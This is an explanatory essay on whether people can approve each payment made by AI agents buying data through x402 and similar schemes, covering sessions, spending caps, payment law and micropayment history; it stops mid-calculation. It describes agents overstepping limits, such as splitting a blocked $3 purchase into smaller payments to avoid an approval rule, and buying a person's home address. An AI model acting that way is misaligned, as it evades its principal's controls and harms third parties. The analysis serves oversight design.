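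The assumption about opening costs favors sessions. *Atomic ZK-Proof-Gated Settlement for x402 Agent Payments* measured one experimental design and found that opening the escrow was the largest cost per request once other checks were batched. Even if each session transaction cost ten times as much as an ordinary settlement, the fees would total only about five cents, and the session would be cheaper than separate settlements after 20 calls.

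Software settings matter more. In x402's batch scheme, a client by default deposits five times the price of a call, or half a cent here. If every call costs its full price, 10,000 calls need 2,000 deposits, and the deposit fees alone would be $5.20. A developer can avoid this by raising the deposit, but this locks up more money with one seller. An MPP seller that collected every 60 seconds during an hour-long session would pay about 16 cents in fees.

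Spreading purchases over many sellers undoes the saving. The consultant's 400 lookups from five sellers take five sessions and ten transactions, which cost 2.6 cents in fees instead of $1.04. Buying them from 400 sellers would take 800 transactions, twice as many as paying for each lookup directly.

### Requests, authorizations, settlements and decisions

In these schemes, the agent's requests, its wallet's authorizations, the resulting settlements, and a person's decisions can all differ in number. The first three counts are listed below for the same 10,000 calls to one seller.

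| Arrangement | Requests | Authorizations | Settlements |
|---|---|---|---|
| x402 "exact" | 10,000 | 10,000 signed payments | 10,000 |
| PayWord, in one day | 10,000 | 1 signed commitment and 10,000 tokens | 1 |
| Lottery with a $10 prize | 10,000 | 10,000 tickets | About 1 |
| Deferred, with a daily bill | 10,000 | 10,000 signed commitments | 1 |
| One session | 10,000 | 10,000 vouchers | 1, after an opening deposit |

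The table has no column for human decisions because none of these arrangements fixes how many a person makes. The consultant could set a budget once and let her agent make 10,000 separately settled payments. She could also approve every voucher in a session, which would mean 10,000 decisions about a single settlement. This is possible because the server waits for each voucher before it delivers the next unit, so the agent can hold one back until she answers.

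In Tempo's demonstration, the user first authorizes a $10 "access key", which Tempo says spares the user from signing every voucher. The session groups the settlements, while the key, a separate piece of software with its own limit, lets the user approve many payments at once. Cloudflare's tools for agents offer a similar choice. A developer can supply a function that asks a person to confirm each x402 payment, or set it to "null" so that the agent pays automatically, as Allen and colleagues show in their sample code.

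Grouping can also bypass a control the principal has already set up. If a consultant's contract wallet requires a tap on her phone, she would have to approve the deposit that way. But x402's batch scheme lets the wallet delegate voucher signing to a separate key, which the x402 guide recommends for speed. She then no longer approves individual payments on her phone, and only the size of the deposit limits what the key can spend.

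Whether a person can approve each payment depends on whether "payment" means a voucher or a settlement. If it means a settlement, a person who approves the $10 deposit and then the closing transfer has approved every payment in the session, however fast the agent was buying. If it means a voucher, she has approved one deposit that covers 10,000 payments. The voucher definition better fits the reason for asking, because each voucher lets the seller take more money for another item.

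The consultant would also learn less from approving each voucher than from approving each "exact" payment. An "exact" authorization states the price of one lookup, while a voucher states a running total. If a voucher reads $3.27, she has to subtract the previous total to learn what the latest lookup costs.

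## What a person's approval does in a payment

A shopper who taps a card on a reader does several things at once. She decides that the goods are worth the price, agrees to pay, and may notice a wrong total. The tap also makes her responsible for the purchase, and because she has to be there, she cannot spend faster than she can tap. When software buys lookups at a cent each, these functions no longer have to happen together, and some need a person far less often than others.

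### Five jobs in one click

Most people think of approval as judging whether a purchase is worth the money. Suppose the consultant's agent finds the same company record at one cent from one seller and eight cents from another. A program can pick the cheaper one. The consultant has to decide whether a report on freight companies justifies $4.00 of data, but she can do that once, before the agent starts. A single record is worth nothing to her apart from the report, so prompting her about each one would mean asking her to value something she can't use on its own. The agent needs her approval again before buying something she did not have in mind, such as a $3 market forecast.

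Her instructions may also leave out something a person would have noticed. Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, gives the example of an agent that books a connecting flight that meets every limit the traveller set but leaves only an hour to clear customs and recheck bags, which anyone reading the itinerary might have caught. The equivalent among the lookups would be a company record that is three years out of date. A prompt before payment would be little help, because it shows a seller and a price, and she learns the record's age only after she has paid.

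The click also gives consent, the legal permission that distinguishes a payment from a theft. People routinely consent to many payments at once. For example, a household signs one direct debit form, and the electricity company then collects money every month for years, in amounts nobody could have known at signing.

Catching errors is harder to hand over. In *New Reg E Liability*, an American lawyer's note for banks, Lande (2026) imagines an AI tool that orders 260 chicken nuggets. Kitchen staff can see that the order is absurd, and Lande wonders what happens once another agent runs the kitchen. Unlike that order, a faulty one-cent payment usually doesn't look wrong on its face. If the consultant's agent mistakes a failed-payment reply for a new price and pays for one record 30 times, she gets 30 prompts that each look correct. She would catch the mistake only by remembering the earlier prompts,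 and a program with a list of past purchases does that better.

Approval also establishes who is responsible for a payment. When a manager signs off an invoice, the finance department knows whom to ask about it. However, a manager who holds a budget is also responsible for purchases she never saw, and companies are responsible for software that acts without supervision. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) cites *Moffatt v Air Canada*, a 2024 Canadian case in which a tribunal rejected the airline's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements. Responsibility requires a named person or organisation behind the agent, and the same one can be responsible for 400 payments.

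Finally, the click limits how fast money leaves, as a side effect of the time each approval takes. At ten seconds a prompt, the consultant can release 360 payments an hour, or $3.60 at a cent each. A faulty agent that pays 100 times a second would send 360,000 payments in that hour, worth $3,600, so her approval cuts the possible loss by a factor of a thousand. A wallet with a $5 hourly spending cap protects her about as well, and the cap still holds if she gets tired and starts tapping "yes" to every prompt.

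### Holds, review queues and thresholds

Banks' own checks on payments partly depend on a delay between the instruction and the transfer. A bank that suspects fraud can hold a payment while someone phones the customer, or queue it for staff to review. TRM Labs, a company that traces payments on blockchains, argues that x402 leaves no room for such checks. According to *Who's Actually Paying* (Hodge, 2026), which TRM published on 9 September, the agent signs the payment and the facilitator broadcasts it with no review in between, so confirmation steps, holds and review queues "have nowhere to sit".

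That fairly describes what happens by default, but it is too strong as a claim about what is possible. The consultant's developer can have the agent wait for her before it signs, and a facilitator could briefly hold a payment before settling it. Hodge's claim fits outsiders better. A compliance team at the exchange that sold the consultant her USDC sees the transfer only once it is on the blockchain, when nobody can stop it. Someone on the buyer's side or the facilitator therefore has to build any check that works.

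Hodge also argues that machine payments fall below nearly every value threshold and above nearly every count threshold, so controls made for human spending "miss them from both directions". Suppose a monitoring team flags any payment above $1,000 and any account that makes more than 50 payments an hour. The consultant's 400 lookups each cost far less than $1,000, but if she buys them all within an hour, the 51st gets her account flagged although nothing is wrong.

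The value rule misses the payments, while the count rule flags all of them, honest or not, so the team would soon have to raise it or switch it off. Neither rule distinguishes a working agent from a broken one. A $100 limit on total spending per hour would work better because it would allow the consultant's $4.00 and stop the runaway agent within two minutes. Hodge recommends monitoring "built for volume rather than value". The recommendation comes from a company that sells monitoring, and counting payments without adding up the money would still not distinguish a working agent from a broken one.

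### Salami fraud

A total can also hide a theft if the thief takes little enough from each victim. In salami fraud, someone takes many slices, each too thin for its owner to notice. Suppose a seller summarises shipping reports under the "upto" scheme. The consultant signs for up to five cents, the work comes to 1.3 cents, and the seller takes 1.5. Over 50 summaries she loses ten cents. If the seller does the same to 100,000 buyers, it collects

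50 × $0.002 × 100,000 = $10,000,

and none of them has lost enough to complain about.

In *The Mental Accounting Barrier to Micropayments* (1996), computer scientist Nick Szabo points out that a bill that only summarises charges lets small false or exaggerated ones pass unnoticed and gives the customer no information that would help her spend less. Fraud and error can also go unnoticed in a bill that lists every charge, if it is too complex to read. The consultant might miss an extra ten cents whether she receives one line that reads "Summaries: $0.75" or 50 lines with a price on each.

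Approving each payment does not prevent overcharging when a person approves a five-cent ceiling before the work starts, because the seller can inflate the charge afterwards. Under the "exact" scheme, a seller cannot take more than the person signed for, but it can quote 1.1 cents to every agent it expects to accept anything below two cents.

Szabo also suggested that a program could check electricity bills, as a partial remedy, because units of electricity are interchangeable and the pricing rules are few. The program would be worth writing if it caught enough overcharging for enough people. For x402, a similar program can use the agent's log to compare each settlement on the blockchain with the seller's quote and the item the agent requested. It can also compare prices across sellers, but it could not easily check a charge for a language model's hidden "thinking" text. Szabo described an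 opportunity for fraud but gave no case of it, so how often sellers of machine services overcharge is unknown.

### Repetition, splitting and timing

An agent can also exceed its principal's limits without anybody cheating. *SoK* (Zhang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of blockchain payments between agents, concludes that a series of individually valid payments can exceed the intended limit through repetition, splitting or timing. Several agents working together can do the same by dividing the spending between them. Each of these might look as follows under the consultant's rules.

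| Her rule | What the agents do | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Ask me about anything over $1 | Pay for a $3 forecast in four parts of 75 cents | She never hears of the purchase |
| No more than two cents a lookup | Buy one record 100 times at a cent | $1 for a single record |
| No more than $5 a day | Spend $5 at 11.59 p.m. and $5 at 12.01 a.m. | $10 in two minutes |
| No more than $5 for each agent | Five agents spend $5 each | $25 on one report |

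An agent can do this without being malicious. If it has a report to finish and a rule blocks a $3 purchase, it may make four smaller payments just to complete the task.

Zhang and colleagues based this conclusion on an analysis of how the systems work, not on measured losses, and they overstate the weakness in one respect. They describe wallet rules as limits on single transactions that do not capture cumulative spending, but the existing designs they review include programmable wallets that enforce rate limits and cumulative caps. A total cap of $5 for the whole report, applied to one wallet that all the agents share, would stop the last two sequences in the table at $5. It would limit the damage from the first two but not prevent them. The agent would still have bought a forecast without asking, and $1 of the consultant's $5 would still have gone on 100 copies of one record.

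Lawmakers have dealt with split payments before. The European Commission's 2023 proposal for new payment rules, in EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2023)367* (2023), exempts some purchases charged to a phone bill. To qualify, each payment must be no more than €50, and a subscriber's payments must total no more than €300 a month. Without the monthly cap, a seller could charge €500 as ten payments of €50 and stay within the exemption.

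Spending caps also do nothing when the purpose of the spending changes. If the consultant's client cancels the report at noon and she forgets to tell the agent, it can go on buying freight data until the budget runs out. Zhang and colleagues describe this as a gap between formal permission and substantive consent, because the principal gives permission beforehand and the system never checks whether she would still give it. An attacker who takes over the agent can use the same permission until somebody revokes it. Zhang and colleagues propose that wallets check each payment against the agent's history, including how much it has spent, how often and with whom, and tighten the rules when the pattern changes.

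### Consent to a series in payment law

Under the second Payment Services Directive (PSD2), the main EU law on payments, a payment is authorised only if the payer has consented to it, but she may consent to a single payment or to a series. She and her payment provider agree the form of consent and may also agree spending limits. She can withdraw consent to a series at any time, and any later payment is then unauthorised. On this reading, the consultant could approve "business data up to $5 until midnight" and would not have to approve each payment within those limits.

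The Directive also protects payers who give open-ended permission. When the seller's side initiates a payment that the payer authorised without an exact amount, she can claim the whole sum back from her provider if it was more than she could reasonably have expected, taking into account her earlier spending pattern. She has eight weeks to ask. This protection would suit an inflated "upto" charge well, although few people would file a claim for 1.5 cents.

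These rules may apply to x402 only in part, if at all. According to the text on EUR-Lex (2025), the EU's official law database, the Directive's main rules on information, consent and refunds cover payments in a member state's currency between providers located in the Union. Other paragraphs extend parts of these rules to foreign currencies, so paying in dollar tokens does not by itself exclude a payment. A bigger obstacle is that the Directive places the duty to refund on a payment provider, and the consultant may not have one if she holds the keys to her own wallet. The facilitator submits her payment but never holds her money.

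The European Parliament has provisionally scheduled its vote on PSD2's successor for 14 December 2026, and most of the new rules would apply only from late 2028 or 2029, according to The Paypers' *PSD3 and PSR clear ECON, fraud rules due from late 2028*. Both that article and Legal 500's *EU PSD3/PSR* (2026) describe a new right to a refund for consumers tricked by a fraudster posing as their own payment provider. This kind of fraud is a different problem from an agent overspending on its principal's behalf.

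US law defines a series of payments more narrowly. Regulation E, which covers electronic transfers from consumer accounts, defines a preauthorised transfer as one "authorized in advance to recur at substantially regular intervals". The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official interpretation, *Comment for 1005.2 Definitions*, gives the example of a monthly bill that a bank pays without further action by the customer. Four hundred lookups that an agent makes in one afternoon, as it needs them, do not recur at regular intervals.

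A payment can be authorised even if the person did not approve it individually. Under Regulation E, a transfer is unauthorised if someone other than the consumer makes it without actual authority and the consumer gets no benefit from it. An agent that buys what a consumer told it to buy has her authority. The rules have no specific category for an irregular series of payments. The category for advance permission fits regular payments such as rent and subscriptions, so an agent's purchases have to fit under the general rules about letting somebody else use your account.

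### Liability and disputes

Under the CFPB's interpretation of those general rules, a consumer who gives a card or code to someone, such as a family member or co-worker, is fully liable if that person goes beyond what she allowed, until she tells the bank that the person may no longer make transfers. Goodwin applies the same principle to software and explains how the result depends on the means of payment.

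| Payment | US rules | If the agent exceeds its instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Debit card or transfer from a consumer account | Regulation E | The consumer bears the loss until she notifies the bank |
| Consumer credit card | Regulation Z | The charge arguably counts as authorised, but she can dispute goods that she did not accept or that did not arrive as agreed, and the seller usually bears the loss |
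| Business payment order or wire transfer | Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code | The customer bears the loss if the bank followed the agreed security procedure in good faith |

The consultant buys data for her work, so a payment from her business account could fall in the last row, where a bank that followed the agreed procedure is not liable even if the payment was unauthorised.

Goodwin calls the division of losses between customers and banks "largely settled". Lande, who also advises banks, is less sure and warns them that they may end up paying for agents' mistakes. The CFPB's wording supports Goodwin's view if a program counts as a "person" to whom the consumer gave access. Lande's best counterargument relies on an exception for fraud, under which a transfer is unauthorised if someone obtained the card or code by deceiving the consumer. This exception might cover a developer who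 promised spending limits that the agent did not have. Neither lawyer cites a court decision on an agent's purchase.

Both agree that the law is unclear once an agent exceeds its instructions, and Goodwin sees the main uncertainty in disputes between the user and the company that provides the agent. No statute settles those disputes, so courts would have to look at what the user said, how the agent interpreted it and what records exist. According to Chargeflow, a company that sells tools for handling card disputes, US Federal Trade Commission chairman Andrew Ferguson said in September 2026 that this was not the time for new laws on AI agents. He also warned companies against using agents to avoid blame.

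Goodwin thinks having users review the terms before every purchase would reduce legal risk more than letting the agent fill the gaps, but would make the product less attractive. The firm also advises providers to record what the user reviewed and authorised, when, and under what conditions, and warns that a checkbox is not enough. By that standard, 400 taps on "approve" would be weak evidence if each prompt showed only a seller and a price. One written instruction with a budget, a list of permitted data and an end time would be better evidence of what the consultant wanted. Her taps would be better evidence that she knew about a particular payment.

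A blockchain entry proves that 10,000 units of USDC went from one wallet to another. As Zhang and colleagues note, it does not show why the agent paid or whether the seller delivered, and any logs of the service are kept separately. The entry also does not reliably show whose agent it was. Hodge notes that owners can declare an agent's address as theirs in public registries, but most do not, and nobody verifies the claims. Blycha and colleagues, who are promoting their own registration system, write that current protocols can show that an agent had technical permission to act but not who is legally responsible for it.

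Disputes over single payments would be impractical even with perfect records, because nobody can investigate a one-cent complaint for less than a cent. Visa points out that the rules for reversing card payments assume one clear order, and that no settled way exists to reverse a payment that has passed through a chain of agents. Suppose the consultant's agent pays another agent for a port traffic summary, and that agent buys figures from five sellers, one of which sends false data. She could reasonably dispute the price of the summary, or of the whole report. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (Gong, 2026) holds that the legal principal remains a person or institution, and that the test is whether every economically important step stayed within that principal's mandate. Applying that test to the port summary would mean tracing five purchases she never knew about.

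### A harmful purchase for one cent

A bad payment can have worse results than lost money, which is the worst outcome considered so far. Suppose the consultant wants to know who runs each freight company, and her agent pays a data seller one cent for the home address and daily movements of one company's finance director.

The price is low and within the $5 budget. The seller delivers what the listing promised, so there is no error or fraud, and a single payment does not trip a rate limit. The consultant permitted purchases of business data, and a court might accept that this was one. She may be held responsible for the purchase later, but the seller and the agent have already spread the director's address, and nobody can undo that. The harm falls on the director, who was not a party to the payment.

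This is the best case for having a person approve each payment. If the agent had to ask only above a certain sum, it would ask about this purchase only if the consultant had set the sum at zero. If she had, and the prompt read "home address and daily movements", she would probably refuse. But the seller writes the description, and "director profile, $0.01" would look like the other company records. To refuse for the right reason, she would need to see the goods or know the seller.

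The consultant could instead have the agent ask her about what it is buying and from whom. Goodwin recommends pausing for confirmation when the merchant, amount or payment method is unusual. If the agent asked about each new seller and each new kind of data, she would get perhaps ten questions for her 400 lookups, and the number would grow with the variety of her purchases rather than their quantity. She could also forbid personal data outright and have a program check each request before the wallet signs.

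These rules work only if someone makes the checks. Zhang and colleagues point out that agents choose sellers they can reach and whose service fits the task, and rarely check for sanctions, licences or local law before committing to pay. A valid payment can therefore go to a seller that the principal is forbidden to deal with, or to an impostor with a similar web address. Approving a seller once is not always enough either, because it may offer harmless and harmful items at the same price.

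A series of payments can be harmful even when each payment is harmless on its own. A seller might offer the position of a car at a given minute for one cent. The consultant's agent would learn very little from one position, and the consultant could reasonably approve buying it. Thirty positions, bought over a month at the same hour, show where the driver lives and when the house is empty. The consultant could look carefully at each of the thirty prompts and still approve them all, because the danger would be visible only to someone who saw the purchases together.

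## Why people would not make micropayments, and whether software agents change that

Companies have tried since the 1990s to sell web pages and other small goods for about a cent each, but most people did not buy, so few have ever had to approve thirty such purchases in a month. If the obstacle was the cost of moving the money, stablecoins have largely removed it, for people as well as software. If it was the effort of deciding whether to buy, cheaper payments don't reduce it, and only a buyer that can decide with less effort than a person would make a difference.

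### Early schemes and the fee explanation

In January 1998 Jakob Nielsen, a web design consultant, predicted that most sites not financed by product sales would move to micropayments within two years. Nicholas Negroponte, head of MIT's Media Lab, expected a great rush within one year. David Rosenthal reprints both forecasts in *MilliCent* (2021), a post on DSHR's Blog about a system that the computer maker Digital Equipment developed at the time. MilliCent's users made a few large payments to a broker in return for scrip, a kind of digital coin, which they spent on small purchases.

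MilliCent never became a common way to pay. DigiCash, another pioneer, filed for bankruptcy in November 1998, according to *Micropayments and the Future of the Web*, written while other companies were still running trials. The internet writer Clay Shirky predicted that a new company, BitPass, would fail. The comics artist Scott McCloud, who advised BitPass, called Shirky's logic flawed in *Misunderstanding Micropayments* (2003), but later added a note to the page saying that BitPass had failed and conceding the round to Shirky.

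People who build payment systems tend to blame fees for the lack of micropayments. Satoshi Nakamoto, the pseudonymous inventor of Bitcoin, wrote in 2009 that banks' overhead costs made micropayments impossible. Rosenthal put Bitcoin's average fee at about $3.56 in September 2021. *Bajillion* (2026), a design for clearing agents' payments in bulk, still names the fee on each transaction as the main obstacle. Its target is hundreds of millions of payments a second, each as small as a ten-thousandth of a cent.

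MilliCent failed even though it was designed to make small payments cheap, which counts against the idea that high fees were the obstacle. Odlyzko, who had co-invented a micropayment scheme, judged in *The case against micropayments* (2003) that the known schemes were already cheap and secure enough but lacked a convincing business case. However, a few quick failures do not prove that fees were irrelevant. Odlyzko also points out that credit cards took several decades to become common, and a new payment system has to attract buyers and sellers at the same time, which alone could explain MilliCent's failure.

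### Szabo's argument

Szabo thought the real limit on micropayments was what he called the mental transaction cost, the effort a buyer makes to decide whether a purchase is worth its price.

Szabo's 1999 paper *Micropayments and Mental Transaction Costs* lists three sources of effort for a buyer. Suppose a website offers an article for two cents. The reader has to observe the article's qualities, which is hard before she has read it. She has to choose between it and everything else the money could buy. And she has to guess what she will earn and want later in the month, so that this purchase does not prevent a better one. Szabo borrows an example from the economist Yoram Barzel to show how indirectly buyers observe quality. A shopper wants an apple that tastes good but cannot taste it in the shop, so she goes by its colour.

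A lower price doesn't reduce any of this work. Judging whether an article is any good takes as long at two cents as at two dollars, so below some price the buyer's time is worth more than the article costs. Comparing many varied, cheap goods may also take effort worth more than the goods cost. Sellers respond by bundling goods so that each purchase is large enough to justify the effort of deciding.

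Szabo then assumes that payment technology is free. All three kinds of effort remain, because the technology does not reduce them. Suppose a purchase takes five cents' worth of the reader's effort and the seller pays a 30-cent fee. Abolishing the fee removes most of the total, but the reader still spends five cents' worth of effort on a two-cent article. Szabo expected computing costs to keep falling while mental effort stayed constant, so that work on cheaper payments would matter less and less.

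Shirky made the case more bluntly in December 2000, and Technology Liberation Front (2006), a technology policy blog, quotes the central passage. He argued that every purchase makes the buyer decide whether this much of one thing is worth that much of another. Users would approve a transaction without thinking only if it were free, so some mental cost "cannot be optimized away". Shirky attributed this cost to the decision itself, not to the time it took or the design of the screen. Digital Deliverance, a site critical of him, quotes his 2003 claim that the mental cost rises below a certain threshold, especially for information. This is somewhat plausible, because it is easier to say whether a newspaper is worth a dollar than whether one paragraph is worth a tenth of a cent.

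Vin Crosbie, a consultant on digital publishing, objected that people already pay for water, telephone calls and electricity in tiny amounts without minding. Techdirt's *Debating Micropayments* (2004) replied that these were necessities with no competing supplier. Clark's *Shamefacedly conceded* quotes Shirky making a similar argument, that micropayments could work only where producers have a monopoly. Techdirt's *Error 402* adds that a reader, unlike someone flipping a switch, does not know whether what she gets will be worth the price.

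All of these replies overlook that nobody approves each kilowatt-hour. Szabo noted that people don't even work out which of their appliances wastes the most, because it is "not worth the brain cycles". Crosbie's example therefore shows only that people tolerate very small charges under standing approval.

The web payment company Flattr tried something similar for articles. A reader set a monthly sum, say $5, and clicked a button on pages she liked, and Flattr divided the money among them. She didn't have to decide whether each page was worth five cents, because she paid $5 whatever she clicked. But she had to remember to click and to decide which sites deserved a share. Paying automatically for every visit would have removed both tasks, though Techdirt points out that it could also reward a site she reads only because she hates it.

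### Flat rates and advertising

Odlyzko's evidence is more about metering than about deciding. Consumers will pay more for a flat rate than for a metered one. Telephone companies seem to have learned this from local calls about a century ago and then forgotten it, until large Bell System experiments showed it again in the 1970s.

His best story is about AOL, the internet provider, which charged by the hour until the autumn of 1996. One customer complained to Steve Case, who ran AOL, that the company was cheating her with its hourly price. Case checked her average use and told her that she would pay more under the flat price of $19.95. "I don't care," she said, and repeated that AOL was cheating her. One customer's anger proves little, but if her reaction is typical, a program that compares prices for people will not stop them from disliking metered prices.

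Metered pricing also reduces use. Odlyzko's rule of thumb is that switching from metered to flat pricing raises usage by 50 to 200 per cent. AOL's subscribers tripled their average time online in the year after it switched to flat pricing, though the web was also getting more interesting that year. In the late 1990s the scientific publisher Elsevier took part in PEAK, a trial of different ways of charging for journal articles, and concluded that charging by the article made people hold back or worry about exceeding a budget.

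Szabo explains the preference for flat rates partly as insurance. Customers who cannot predict how much they will use pay a little extra for protection against an uncertain bill. His account overlaps with Odlyzko's, but the two have different implications if a software agent makes the purchasing decisions, because reducing the effort of each purchase would not make the bill more predictable.

Rosenthal thinks Shirky and Odlyzko overlooked that websites, not readers, chose between micropayments and advertising. Readers hated both. Advertising was familiar from newspapers and television and worked even if the reader did nothing, whereas micropayments required her to open an account, keep it topped up and agree to each purchase. On this view, transaction costs were "at most a second-order problem".

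These explanations lead to different expectations once a payment costs almost nothing.

| Main obstacle | What people should do | What should happen when agents buy |
|---|---|---|
| Fees | Start buying articles and songs one at a time | Agents buy one item at a time too |
| Effort of deciding | Go on refusing | Agents buy freely, if they can judge what their principals want |
| Dislike of meters | Go on choosing flat plans | Principals may still want a bill they can predict |
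| Sellers' preference for advertising | See little change while advertising pays better | Sellers start charging, because agents ignore advertisements |

For people, the record so far favours the lower three rows. In *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, a survey by academic and industry researchers, Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) observe that cryptocurrencies cut transaction costs but micropayments still did not catch on, which they attribute to friction in human decision-making. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because a reader who wanted to pay a cent in stablecoins first had to get a wallet and fill it, which is much more trouble than the payment. The payments trade publication PYMNTS, in *Stablecoins Can Power Micropayments. Business Models Will Decide Their Future* (2026), accepts that fees were a barrier but adds that consumers also "voted with their wallets".

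### The claim that agents remove the cost

The newer argument accepts Szabo's diagnosis but replaces the human buyer with a software agent. *Why Stripe’s Machine Payments Protocol Signals A Turning Point For Micropayments*, from the market research firm Forrester, states without qualification that "AI agents have no mental transaction cost". An agent pays a tenth of a cent for a call as one more step in its program. The *Crypto x AI* survey says more cautiously that agents "may" finally unblock micropayments, because they can weigh a small purchase far faster than a person and because users can set policies instead of approving every transaction. *The Agent Economy* (2026) calls human approval an "impossible bottleneck", partly because overseeing a payment of a fraction of a cent costs far more than the payment. That cost would make oversight wasteful, but not impossible.

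Forrester is right that an agent does not feel anxious about the next cent. Its deciding still has a price. At the Machine Payments Protocol guide's sample price for a language model's text, 200 tokens of reasoning about whether to buy a company record cost

200 × $0.000025 = $0.005,

or half the price of the record. For a call priced at a tenth of a cent, the reasoning would cost five times as much as the call. Cheaper models would lower this floor, but some floor remains whenever the agent really does think about each purchase.

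An agent can avoid the expense by following a fixed rule, such as buying any company record under two cents. The agent then doesn't compare anything when it buys, because the consultant did the comparing when she wrote the rule, without seeing the record.

### What the software has to learn

When people in the 1990s proposed "intelligent agents" as the answer to mental costs, Szabo raised two objections. Someone other than the consumer programs the agent, so she has trouble telling whether it acts in her interest or the seller's, and finding out may be at least as hard as reading the full list of charges. She also has no simple way to tell it what she wants.

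He wrote the second problem as a formula in 2006, on his blog, Unenumerated:

decision = f(preferences, budget, environment, prices, price model).

The price model is a forecast of how prices will move. For the consultant's agent, the price comes from the server's 402 reply, the budget from her wallet's settings, and most of the other inputs from the task. Only the consultant can supply the preferences. Szabo thought people hold many of their preferences tacitly, as rules they follow but cannot state, and often learn what they prefer only when the thing is in front of them. For example, the shopper knows a good apple when she bites it but could not have written instructions for choosing one.

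Software does well at making small purchases when the customer's preference is simple. Szabo's example was a Californian scheme that charged households more for electricity at peak times. Customers with a price-sensitive thermostat entered one temperature for each price, for instance 72 degrees Fahrenheit at 9 cents a kilowatt-hour, 74 at 22 cents and 77 at 60 cents. The thermostat then bought electricity with no further input from them. These customers saved twice as much energy as those without the thermostats. However, the settings had to cover only the customer's preferred house temperature.

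Language models have weakened the second objection. The consultant can write "use figures from the last twelve months, and official sources where they exist", which no shopping program of 1999 would have understood. Her purchases are also easier for an agent to judge than a reader's, because she wants a correct report and has no personal taste in port traffic counts. The agent can work out much of a lookup's value from the question it is meant to answer. The tacit preferences Szabo described matter far more for novels, music or holidays, where a good choice depends on what the buyer turns out to like.

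The first objection has held up better. Several companies usually build the agent, its model and its wallet, and the buyer can inspect little of their work. This is a concrete worry because, in Li and colleagues' tests, language models compared sellers quickly and cheaply, but false listings mostly led them to the wrong one.

### Writing instructions and checking results

If the agent decides on each payment, the user still has to tell it what to do and check whether it did it. The Agentic AI Foundation, an industry body, describes a wallet that turns a user's budget into rules, and the agent checks each price against them. Checking prices is the easy part. In Szabo's words, a budget is a crude copy of what somebody expects to want. For example, a budget of "$5, at no more than two cents a lookup" doesn't tell the agent whether to pay for stale records.

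In a business, checking purchases is the larger part of the work. Gong, writing about financial firms, thinks agents can make small repeated decisions, such as whether to buy a dataset, if the firm limits their autonomy. But the firm must then know why the agent bought the data, whether the firm had approved the provider, how much the data cost, whether it arrived, and whether it influenced a decision that mattered. For 400 lookups, that is 2,000 answers. Software can record most of them, but a person has to look at some for the record to protect anyone.

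Suppose the consultant takes ten minutes to write her instructions and afterwards checks one lookup in twenty, at 30 seconds each. Her 400 lookups take

10 minutes + (400 / 20) × 0.5 minutes = 20 minutes,

against about 67 minutes if she answers 400 prompts at ten seconds each. For small jobs the prompts win. Below about 70 lookups she would finish sooner by approving every one, because the ten minutes of writing costs the same for five purchases as for 5,000.

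Her spot checks can also miss errors. If 20 of the 400 records are wrong and she checks 20 at random, there is about a 35 per cent chance that she finds none of the wrong ones. Prompts before payment would not have caught these errors, since she could not have seen the records before paying. Agents save her time by letting one decision cover more payments, and the saving grows with the number of purchases. Each decision still takes some minimum effort.

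The agent can buy help with the checking. *Paying to Know* (2026), a position paper on online shopping, argues that once tireless agents can query and compare everything, matching buyers to products becomes easy, but trustworthy product information stays scarce. It envisions sellers and reviewers releasing this information piece by piece for tiny payments. This turns Szabo's observation cost into a payment. It also adds more payments to judge, because the agent must decide whether each report is worth buying. The paper notes that an agent buying a part for £15 to £35 should not buy expensive reports. For a one-cent lookup, hardly any check would be worth paying for.

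### Bundles and subscriptions

Even a perfect buying agent would not remove sellers' incentive to bundle. Odlyzko argues that sellers can earn more from bundles because customers value the parts differently, whether or not buying takes mental effort. For this reason, Microsoft typically sold its Office package for about half the combined price of its programs.

Suppose the consultant would pay $3 for a set of company records and $1 for port traffic data, while an insurer would pay $1 for the records and $3 for the traffic data. If the seller prices the sets separately, it does best to charge $3 for each. Each customer then buys one set, and the seller takes in $6. If it sells them only as a $4 bundle, both customers buy it and the seller takes in $8. The seller would still prefer the bundle even if the customers' agents compared prices flawlessly.

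Whether the bundle earns more than separate sales depends on what each sale costs the seller. Copying data costs almost nothing, but if every set cost $1.50 to deliver, separate sales would bring a profit of $3 and the bundle only $2. Charging per call therefore makes more sense for computing power or generated images, where each request uses up resources, than for the consultant's records. Odlyzko also notes that sellers usually earn most by offering both, with single items priced higher than they would be without the bundle. An agent that needs one fact and will never come back could still be better off paying that higher price.

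Agents may also make flat plans harder to sell. AOL could offer unlimited hours because people have to sleep. A subscriber's agent could request data all night, and a seller with real costs for each request would soon want to charge by use. Publishers have a different reason to charge, which is that agents read the page and ignore the advertisements. This fits Rosenthal's account. Amazon earned $68.6 billion from advertising in 2025 and, according to *Bajillion*, already blocks dozens of AI crawlers and agents. Because such sites can block agents instead of charging them, they may not sell by the page. PYMNTS expects the outcome to depend on whether companies can make paying per use more attractive than a bundle.

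A flat fee limits what the principal can lose if her agent overuses the service, as Szabo noted in 1999 when he briefly considered customers who delegate their buying. He also suggested a charge per unit with a fixed upper limit, like a prepaid phone card, which is close to what a wallet with a spending cap provides. The cap protects the rest of her money, but it does not insure her against needing more than she planned. If the consultant's lookups average a cent and a half, her $5 pays for 333 of the 400, and the agent has to ask her for more.

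## Four ways approval can be infeasible: cost, numbers, delay and attention

If the consultant's agent asks once for another dollar, she can read the request, think about it and answer. Four hundred requests can cause four problems. Her time may cost more than the approvals can save. The agent may produce requests faster than she can answer them. Each request may hold up work that depends on it. She may also keep approving requests after she has stopped reading them. People who call per-payment approval impossible often mean only one of these problems, and extra money or staff helps with some much more than with others.

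### Cost

An approval costs the approver's time:

cost = s × w / 3,600,

where s is the seconds she spends on it and w is her hourly wage. CryptoSlate's *Tiny x402 payments expose the approval gap holding AI agents back* (2026), a news article, assumes 5 to 15 seconds for a wallet confirmation and $25 an hour:

5 × $25 / 3,600 = $0.035

15 × $25 / 3,600 = $0.104.

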